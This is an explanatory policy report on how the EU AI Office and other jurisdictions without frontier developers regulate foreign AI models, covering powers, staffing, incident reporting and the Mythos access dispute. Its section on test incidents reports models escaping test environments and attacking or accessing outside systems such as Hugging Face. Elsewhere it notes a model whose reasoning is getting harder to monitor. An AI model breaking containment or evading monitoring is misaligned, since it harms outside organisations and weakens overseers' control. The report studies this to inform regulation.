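# Regulating frontier AI without building it: technical competence in jurisdictions that depend on foreign developers

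## What a regulator needs to know, and where that knowledge sits

Frontier AI regulation is the law and official practice governing the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train models at or near this level, and nearly all of them are based in the United States or China. Most of the governments now writing rules for these models are elsewhere. The European Union has gone furthest, with its AI Act of 2024, and countries from Brazil to Singapore have their own guidance, strategies or bills.

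These governments oversee a technology whose developers work abroad, under foreign law. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors have been in that position for decades, with mixed results. Whether an AI regulator can succeed depends first on what it needs to know and who has that knowledge now.

### Who builds frontier models and who writes the rules

In 2025 organisations in the United States released 50 notable AI models, those in China 30, those in South Korea 5 and those in the whole of Europe 2, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. "Notable" is a loose term, because the list is chosen by hand and includes some models for their historical interest or citations. Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the list, also ranks models on a capabilities index, a stricter test, and every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States.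 Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets the frontier at 10^26 training operations, the threshold in SB 53, a 2025 Californian law. As of 30 July 2026, no company headquartered in any of the twenty jurisdictions, which include the EU, had trained a model above that threshold. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are the borderline cases, but both fall short on outside estimates. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that the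 most capable general-purpose models could cause. A European model could therefore fall into the EU's strictest class while remaining far below the Californian threshold, so calling the EU a regulator without developers is a slight simplification.

The location of a developer's headquarters matters because training largely determines what a model can do, and every product that uses the model inherits the result. The country where the developer is based, called the host jurisdiction, can impose duties on the company at that stage. Schwab and colleagues point out that other governments can neither license nor tax these companies. Those governments do control access to their own markets.

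### Power and competence

To regulate well, a government needs both regulatory power and regulatory competence. Regulatory power is the legal and market means to make a company comply, such as fines, orders and refusal of market access. Regulatory competence is the technical ability to judge whether a product is safe and whether a rule would make it safer. An agency that has power but lacks competence may punish harmless conduct and approve a dangerous model. Another may recognize the danger but lack the power to stop the sale.

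The EU is the clearest case of a large regulator without frontier developers. It writes its own law for some 450 million consumers, a market few companies would give up. Norway is in a weaker position because it belongs to the European Economic Area but not to the EU, and so applies single-market legislation that it has no vote on. It is a rule-taker, a jurisdiction that applies rules written elsewhere with little or no say in them. The term describes a jurisdiction's position in a particular policy field better than it describes a whole country. Crum (2025) notes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that the EU is itself a rule-taker in some fields that the United States dominates.

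Rule-taking is different from reliance, in which a regulator bases its own decision on another regulator's assessment but remains legally responsible for the result. Norway can adopt an EU rule and still do all its own checking under it, while an agency that writes its own rules can use a foreign agency's test results to apply them. Reliance saves money, but it requires enough competence to judge whether the other regulator's work is trustworthy and answers the local question. Strong regulators have been wary of it. In 1997 the EU and the United States agreed to accept some of each other's evaluation procedures for medicines, but resistance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) largely stalled the scheme.

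### Regulatory capacity and the Brussels Effect

In *Even Giants Need a Club*, Bach and Newman (2005) argued that a large market gives a government only latent power abroad, and that the government needs regulatory capacity to use it. They were responding to a common view that market size determines a regulator's influence, because companies want access and so they and their governments comply. They defined regulatory capacity as the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce a set of market rules, and divided it into expertise (trained staff, budget, years of experience), coherence (one body clearly in charge) and legal authority to impose sanctions.

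They multiply these components, so capacity = expertise × coherence × sanctioning authority, and a regulator that scores zero on any of them has no capacity. A very low score on one component can also outweigh high scores on the others. To use invented numbers, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.072, while 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.15. The formula is an assumption, since Bach and Newman judged their cases qualitatively. Still, it is a useful corrective to the idea that large enough fines can make up for a lack of expertise.

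The evidence against market size as the explanation for regulatory influence is fairly good. Between 1983 and 1991, American securities markets went from almost five times the size of the main European ones to less than twice their size, yet this was when US regulators set out to export their rules. In 1980, 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges banned insider trading, and by 1998, 83 of 97 did. Europe's influence grew from the late 1990s, when the relative size of the two markets was hardly changing. Bach and Newman (2007) extended the argument to Europe's growing influence across many sectors.

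A later paper, *Governing Lipitor and Listerine* (Bach and Newman, 2008), makes a sharper comparison because it looks at the same two markets, the United States and the EU, in both medicines and cosmetics. The United States led in medicines for decades. The FDA required every drug sold in America to pass the same approval process, wherever its maker was based, and inspected factories overseas. The United States left cosmetics mostly to industry self-regulation, while the EU kept binding lists of permitted and prohibited ingredients, and governments in South America and South-East Asia copied the EU. Bach and Newman add that regulatory capacity takes years to build, so governments usually deal with new problems using the institutions they already have.

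These studies explain regulators' influence, not the quality of their rules. Most of the strong regulators in them also had a strong industry at home. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, their model agency, was surrounded by a domestic community of securities lawyers and academics. The cases therefore show that expertise matters, but leave open whether an agency can acquire it without a domestic industry.

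Regulatory capacity is also one of five conditions in the best-known theory of EU influence. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, uses the term "Brussels Effect" for the way EU rules become worldwide practice through market forces, without treaties or threats. The jurisdiction needs a large market, regulatory capacity, and a political preference for strict rules. It must also regulate something inelastic, meaning something that cannot move away to escape the rule, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, the company's production or conduct must be non-divisible, meaning that the company is better off following one standard worldwide than a strict one in Europe and a laxer one elsewhere. The effect also depends heavily on a company's share of the European market. An EU directive on scrapped cars changed the practices of Japanese and Korean manufacturers because they sold many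 cars in Europe, but it had almost no effect on American manufacturers, which sold hardly any there.

Interviewed some years later in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that non-divisibility is the most analytically important condition in the theory. It is also the condition in most doubt for AI, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. On one view, a developer can keep the trained model identical everywhere and vary only the paperwork, cheaply giving Europeans full documentation and everybody else the minimum. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and a separate European model would cost more than worldwide compliance. The second view looks stronger for frontier models, where the duties that matter most concern testing and safeguards, though a developer can also delay or withhold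 a European release.

Crum doubts the Brussels Effect for a different reason. EU privacy law dealt with harms that legislators already understood, but there is deep uncertainty about what the risks of AI are, so the AI Act is procedural and open-ended. He expects governments to watch one another and copy selectively. If he is right, the EU needs more competence than the Brussels Effect suggests, because it will have to keep learning after the law is in force.

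Bradford deliberately leaves aside whether strict standards are desirable. A jurisdiction could meet all five conditions and still spread a bad rule around the world. The more power it has, the more its technical mistakes harm other people.

### The pessimist's argument

The case against regulation from a distance goes like this:

1. Sound safety rules require current technical knowledge of the thing they govern.
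2. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down, and those people work for the developers.
3. Such knowledge reaches regulators mainly through staff who move between industry and government, through routine casework on real products, and through joint research.
4. These channels narrow when the developers are in another country.

It follows that a government without developers at home will fall behind, and that its rules will get worse however large its fines are.

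How much current technical knowledge a regulator needs depends on the rule. Enforcing a requirement that chatbots disclose they are machines takes almost no understanding of how the models work. A regulator needs to know a great deal more if developers must test for dangerous capabilities before release, because someone has to decide which tests are meaningful, and a test that separated safe from unsafe models two years ago may not do so now. The argument concerns rules of this second kind.

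The argument depends on the claim about tacit knowledge, which is easy to overstate if tacit knowledge is confused with secret information. Developers have become more secretive. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models, and that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. But a regulator with legal power can order a company to hand over secret information such as a test report, a training log or an incident file. It cannot use such an order to obtain the judgement of an engineer who has watched fifty training runs and knows which odd result to worry about, or which safety test a model can pass while remaining unsafe. Nobody has measured how much of the knowledge that matters for safety is tacit. If the share is small,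 a regulator can get most of what it needs through legal power, and the argument is much weaker.

The channels also differ in how much they depend on geography. Casework depends on law. The FDA gained experience with foreign drugs and factories because American law gave it the file on every one of them, and a government that requires foreign developers to submit their models for review would learn from the reviews in the same way. Staff moves and joint research depend much more on proximity, personal networks, and people's willingness to change jobs without changing countries.

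### What absorptive capacity adds

The best theoretical support for the pessimist comes from research on companies. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that firms with prior related knowledge make better use of discoveries made elsewhere than other firms with the same access to them. They defined absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it, and argued that firms often build it as a by-product of their own research.

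People learn by attaching new material to what they already know. In one experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. An organisation may have one well-informed person who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues, but the colleagues still need enough background to understand the explanation. For a government, this suggests that a distinguished scientific adviser, or an expert panel that meets a few times a year, is not enough to make an agency competent.

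Cohen and Levinthal also argued that an organisation's own research matters more when outside knowledge is harder to learn, either because it is complex or because its producers did not have the learner's needs in mind. Frontier AI seems hard to learn about for both reasons. Developers do research to build and sell models, while a regulator wants to know how a model might fail and whether a given rule would help. The regulator will find published answers to the first question more often than to the second.

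For latecomers, the most worrying idea in Cohen and Levinthal's "Absorptive Capacity" is "lockout". An organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to see which developments are important, so it sees no reason to invest again, and catching up gets harder each year. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm needs some absorptive capacity already in order to value it properly. Likewise, a ministry with no AI specialists is badly placed to notice that it needs them.

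Cohen and Levinthal were writing about firms that wanted to profit from new technology, whereas a regulator has the easier task of judging a product that somebody else has made. Their empirical test was also indirect. It examined whether firms' research spending responds to how much there is to learn and how hard it is to learn, and did not measure absorptive capacity itself. More importantly, they argue that an organisation must do its own research, not that the industry must be local. A government laboratory in a country with no frontier developer could therefore build absorptive capacity if it had the money, the computing power and model access, meaning permission to test a model directly instead of reading the developer's reports about it. The theory supports the pessimist's claim that the knowledge is difficult to pass on, but weakens the inference that a regulator needs developers in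 its own country to acquire it.

### Reasons to doubt the pessimist

A government scientist in Oslo or Seoul can read the same published AI research as one in Washington, and can download and examine an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may copy). AI research is also spreading out geographically, and China, which trails in notable models, leads the world in publications and citations. Papers and open models help a lot in understanding how models work in general. They help less with the newest models, which Stanford HAI describes as the least transparent and which companies tend to offer only as an online service. A regulator that learned only from open models would be studying technology some months behind the products it regulates. That delay may be tolerable for writing rules, but much less so for deciding whether a particular release is safe.

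Governments can also hire. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head of population. These figures suggest that talent is available outside the host countries, but they cover AI researchers of every kind, and far fewer people have recent experience of training frontier models. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, has to compete with the developers for them. Cohen and Levinthal caution that new technical staff take considerable time to become useful, because they have to learn the organisation's routines and needs, and that they need competent colleagues already in place. Recruits' inside knowledge also goes out of date quickly after they leave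 the laboratory. Hiring therefore works better when governments recruit steadily into a team that does its own research than when they recruit only once.

One objection to the pessimist's argument is that any channel that brings a regulator knowledge can also bring influence. This can lead to capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Officials who came from a company, or hope to work for one, may see problems as the company does. Years of casework with the same engineers build trust, whether or not the engineers have earned it, and a joint research programme gives the regulator a reason to avoid disputes with the company. Host governments have a further motive to be lenient, because the industry brings them jobs, tax revenue and strategic advantage. Critics have accused the US Federal Aviation Administration of capture in its oversight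 of Boeing. A foreign regulator has fewer friends in the company and less of a national stake in its success, so it may be more willing to ask awkward questions.

Distance is only a partial protection, though. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written before the Act became law, points out that the Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards organisations, which have worked closely with international ones for decades. This gives foreign companies a clear route into the drafting, where they bring political influence along with expertise that the drafters need. Pressure can also come from the developers' home government. Crum describes how American objections to EU digital rules, together with complaints from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing implementation of the Act.

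Distance also makes regulators more dependent on developers for information. A regulator that cannot test a model has to accept the developer's account of it, however independent its officials are. It can reach the industry's preferred conclusion without any revolving door or cosy relationship, because it has no other information. Distance is probably useful mainly to regulators that can already do their own technical work.

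### Five questions for the cases

None of this can be settled in general terms, since so much depends on how large the tacit share of the knowledge is and on how well a particular agency has organised itself. Actual regulators provide better evidence. The same five questions apply to an AI enforcement unit in Brussels and to a nuclear licensing authority in the Gulf:

1. **Who held the knowledge?** It may have been the manufacturer alone, the host regulator, or scientists with no stake in the product. It also matters whether the knowledge was tacit or merely confidential.
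2. **How did the regulator get it?** Possible routes include its own tests, the company's files, experienced recruits and another regulator's assessment. An agency that relied on someone else's work should have been able to tell good work from bad.
3. **What legal power did it have?** The test is whether it could demand information and keep the product off the market, and whether it was willing to do so.
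4. **What did it catch or miss?** The most telling comparison is with the host regulator looking at the same product. If both missed a fault, distance was not the cause.
5. **What did the arrangement cost?** Salaries and laboratories are the obvious part. Delay for patients, passengers or users counts too, as does any loss of independence.

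## The European AI Office: enforcing rules on models built abroad

The European Commission opened the AI Office in 2024. Until 2 August 2026 the Office could ask developers for information but could not compel them to answer, so there are only four months of enforcement to judge it by. Its work in the two years before that, when it had to find staff and turn the AI Act into something developers could follow, is probably better evidence of its competence.

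### What the Act requires and what the Office can enforce

The Act sorts models by the computation used to train them. Under the Commission guidelines summarised in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. The company that puts the model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must keep technical documentation for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

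Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation.

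A developer does not need a licence to release a model under the Act. It assesses the model itself and keeps the evidence, which the Office can check after release. The FDA, by contrast, must see a file on every new drug before a company can sell it. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply with the Act, makes the EU system slightly more like the FDA's, because companies that sign it send the Office a safety report on each new model with systemic risk. Officials read these reports but do not approve the model.

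The Office's own powers escalate, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains:

- **Article 91** lets it demand technical documentation, model reports and other compliance material.
- **Article 92** lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model and its source code. It can use this power when the documents prove insufficient, or when the Act's Scientific Panel of outside experts issues a formal alert.
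- **Article 93** lets it require a company to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the extreme case it can make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101** lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion. EU privacy law (4%) and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (6%), have higher ceilings, but Christoph points out that the Commission imposes AI fines itself. Privacy enforcement depends on 27 national systems, some of them short of staff.

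Two less conspicuous tools may give officials more access to developers' tacit knowledge. The Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). An interview gets officials closer to an engineer's judgement than a compliance file does. The Office also runs a confidential channel where people who work with the developers can report violations.

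The Office's power to order a model withdrawn works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers. An order to the developer cannot retrieve copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded. Withdrawal is the Office's strongest remedy, but it is least effective against the leading Chinese developers because they favour open weights.

### Who supplied the technical judgement

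The main attraction of the 10^25 threshold is that a small agency can apply it. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, but nobody knows how dangerous the finished model will be. However, computation is only a rough proxy for capability, and there is no firm basis for choosing one threshold over another; California's is ten times as high. Because the threshold can misclassify models, the AI Act lets the Commission move it or designate a model that falls below it, and lets a provider argue that a model above it is harmless. Making those decisions takes expertise that applying the threshold does not.

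The figure also comes from the company, and outsiders can only estimate it. In November 2026, three non-profit groups, with researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked for the capacity to verify those claims, including computation and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

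The Code of Practice sets out most of what a developer must do once its model crosses the threshold. The AI Office led the drafting, with outside specialists, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chairing the working groups. Developers, academics and campaigners commented on drafts. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

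This was a sensible way for an agency with few specialists to borrow expertise, but the Code leaves many important decisions to the companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's published safety report on its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during testing doesn't show whether the model is unable to help or merely unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model had the ability. The Code did not require this cautious choice, which OpenAI disclosed, and another company could count refusals as failures and make its model look much safer.

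Her second example is harder to settle with better testing. The same report acknowledges that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its alignment (its disposition to behave as intended) as the main safeguard. Under the Code, the company is the first to decide whether the public should accept that trade-off, though the question is not a technical one.

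Martino Lena proposes that the Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers make such choices, and require each company to explain what it decided at each. Officials could then compare companies and spot outliers, but they would still need people who could run the test both ways to determine which outliers were wrong.

### Staff, pay and outside experts

The Office has grown quickly. In early 2025 it had about 85 staff, about 30 of whom worked on the Act, according to Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. By that autumn the total had passed 125, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At the end of July 2026 a Commission official put the total at 145 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

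Only a minority of these people supervise frontier models. The official counted 38 in the safety unit, which does this work, and 34 in the unit for regulation and compliance. Other counts of the safety unit that summer range from 36, in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, to more than 40, the figure Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, gave Parliament in June. Virkkunen said in her reply, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, that most of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity.

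Thirty-eight people spread over half a dozen leading developers comes to about six per company. That is just enough to read reports and ask follow-up questions, but hardly enough to test each company's models independently for biological, cyber, manipulation and loss-of-control risks, especially as new models keep coming out. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, concludes that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

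The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU budget for 2027. If it fills them all, the two units will have about 110 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, has called for at least 160 by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone, and Voss wants at least 200 in the two units. There is no settled method behind either figure, but the Office's workload is growing. A package of amendments to the Act also makes the Office the sole supervisor of AI products built on their maker's own model, and of AI systems inside the largest online platforms. In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament, from several political groups, warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

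The AI Office has difficulty hiring technical staff because of low pay, slow recruitment and a citizenship rule. Transformer found job advertisements offering between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with a low tax rate, at a time when technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Commission pay scales leave little room to offer more. Hiring takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Commission staff must also be EU citizens, which excludes most of the world's AI researchers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, has no such restriction for many technical posts, and it started with more than twice the Office's funding.

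Senior posts took longest to fill. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until enforcement began in August 2026. The safety unit still had no head in the autumn of 2025, although the rules it was to supervise already applied. If Cohen and Levinthal are right about new recruits, the delay probably did more damage than the vacancies alone would indicate.

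The Office has still attracted good people. Early recruits to the safety unit came from Oxford, Google and AISI, though at least two of the Office's staff have since left for AISI. A government can therefore build a team with recent laboratory experience without having a domestic frontier developer, but other employers will keep trying to hire its members.

The Office relies on outsiders to fill gaps. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts and first met in the summer of 2026, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Besides advising, its members can issue a formal alert that can trigger an evaluation, and the Office can appoint them to carry it out. But they have other jobs, and the Office's own staff must know enough to brief them and use their findings.

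The Office also depends on outside evaluators. Developers of models with systemic risk are supposed to involve external testers, but a tester who relies on the company for income or access may be reluctant to report bad news. In July 2026 the Office held a workshop with evaluation experts from 19 organisations on a system for scoring testers' qualifications and independence, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system is a clever use of a small staff, because officials who cannot repeat every test can still judge who is fit to run one. There may be too few testers, though. Christoph considers the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models even smaller than the Office's own team.

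Before August, the Office and its evaluators also had trouble getting access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. That would address the problem of tacit knowledge most directly, but it would also put officials in daily contact with the engineers they are supposed to question.

### The first requests for information

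On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the Office sent providers a document titled "Simple request for information". *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose law firm represents such companies, describes supervision until then as very cooperative. The Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready, and it asked further questions of those whose models carry systemic risk.

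Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how the leading developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers received no request because the Office was already in close contact with them. Separately, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests.

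These questions are well chosen, but they concern the companies' procedures, not the behaviour of the models. That suits an agency of this size. It also lets the Office compare several companies' answers to the same question and see whose practice is weakest, which no single developer can do. To check whether the answers are true, the Office would have to use the evaluation powers in Article 92.

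A company that ignores a first request receives another, and can then face a fine. Christoph compares the Office's position with the early months of the Digital Services Act, when the Commission opened proceedings against X and other platforms but fined nobody in the first year. He thinks the platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers. But the team that handled those cases was larger and had years of experience in competition work.

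### Models that attacked outside systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests, and in September Google reported a similar case. According to Schwab and colleagues, AISI, a government body, also recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems and people across ten of its own evaluation runs.

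The Commission lists both cyber attacks and loss of control as systemic risks, so the Hugging Face case was a direct test of the Act. The Office did not discover it. "We learned of it from a corporate blog," complained Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act. American legislators were also responding to OpenAI's disclosure when they introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, so distance does not explain why the Office heard late.

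The law itself is a bigger worry, because the Act largely exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. It does cover trials in real-world conditions, but that provision fits a planned trial better than a model's escape. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as "product legislation", built on concepts such as placing a product on the market. A company that tests a model on its own computers has not placed it on the market. The strongest remedies, withdrawal and recall, also apply only to models already on sale. Even then, according to Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, the provider can reply that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one.

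Bach and Newman's point that governments usually respond to new problems with existing institutions applies here. The EU has regulated products for decades, and its laws assume that a product cannot hurt the public before it is sold. This is true of most products, such as a faulty lift still in the factory, but a frontier model with internet access can do harm before it is released. The exemption had a respectable purpose, since it spares researchers duties meant for commercial products, but a better-informed legislature might have excluded the most capable models from it.

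The reporting rules are also unclear. OpenAI sent Brussels a serious-incident report on the Hugging Face incident, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. OpenAI filed no report on an earlier incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to be reportable. Companies therefore have to interpret the law themselves when deciding whether to report, even though they have an interest in the outcome.

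### The comparison with California

A law written near the developers should have fewer of these faults if distance causes them. California's SB 53 comes from the home state of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Gomez and colleagues compared its incident rules with the AI Act's in a 2026 study that Schwab and colleagues summarise. The terms SB 53 uses for harms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterparts in the EU rules.

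The study also found no duty to report near misses, no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and concluded that the lack of a domestic frontier developer does not cause them.

The events of 2026 show why the omissions matter. Within a few months, models from three developers reached outside systems during tests. A regulator with reports on all the incidents, including minor ones, could more easily have seen a pattern. A duty to report near misses would also have removed much of the doubt about RubyGems.

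The comparison is evidence that distance from the laboratories did not cause these particular gaps, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of distance in general. A state legislature may be close to the laboratories and still know little about them. The companies can also lobby it more easily, and they have reason to resist a duty to report every near miss. California and Brussels could therefore have left out the same requirement for different reasons.

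California's law is clearer and better than the EU's on testing before release. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. However, its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size. The EU's fines could make a developer take such a provision seriously.

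### The Commission's reply and the pending cases

The Commission disputes the claim that the Act does not cover models in testing. It told Soares that a provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this reading, containing a model during a test is part of the risk management that the Act already requires, and an escape is evidence that the provider managed the risk badly.

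The argument is persuasive for a model that the company sells or is preparing to sell in the EU. It is much less persuasive for a model the company never releases, because the Act's duties apply to providers who put models on the European market. If a developer kept its most capable model for its own use, the Commission would need another ground for intervening.

Asked in September 2026 whether Europe needed new safeguards, a spokesperson replied that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce its existing ones. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Both are largely right about the Office's legal powers over models already on sale, and some of the Commission's critics agree. Benifei believes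 that the Office can already obtain access, run evaluations and restrict dangerous models, but that it lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

The Office's handling of the two American companies is the best evidence so far of how much expertise it has. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests in October. To reach that judgement, officials had to know what a sufficient answer would contain. By late November the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Staff merely checking paperwork would have been unlikely to ask, as the Commission also did, about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI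 acknowledged in its report on Astra.

Using the powers has political consequences. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. A fine on an AI developer would probably bring the same response, and the Commission would have to weigh the fine against trade and security interests unrelated to model safety.

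Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. If it fines the companies on that basis, they can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which would then decide how far the research exemption extends.

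## Claude Mythos in 2026: which governments could test the model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, and governments across Europe wanted to examine it. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that Anthropic refused to sell it to the public. Britain's AISI tested it almost immediately, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited five months to test any Mythos model. During those months, the US government cut off access for all foreign users.

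### From April to September

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave Mythos Preview to chosen organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic had already used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

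AISI published its assessment the following week. European agencies had much less information. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI learned something about how the model worked from those talks, but it could not run any tests. ENISA would not comment. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but nobody would say whether the two had discussed Mythos.

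Pressure on Anthropic grew in May. The European Parliament's internal market committee invited the company to a hearing on 6 May, but Anthropic declined, citing short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, confirmed at the hearing that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. Thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, calling for ENISA to get access to the model.

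The following week OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, its model for security work. Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, welcomed the offer and said there had been "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, he avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

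Volpicelli (2026), in *Anthropic to give EU’s cybersecurity agency access to Mythos*, reports that by the end of the month Commission officials had flown to San Francisco to ask Anthropic's executives in person for access to the model. That weekend the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two sides still had to agree terms, including how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used the model. A source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the European side also needed a framework to keep the access secure.

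On 9 June, with those talks unfinished, Anthropic released two new models. Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model but has much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and it said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for all customers to comply.

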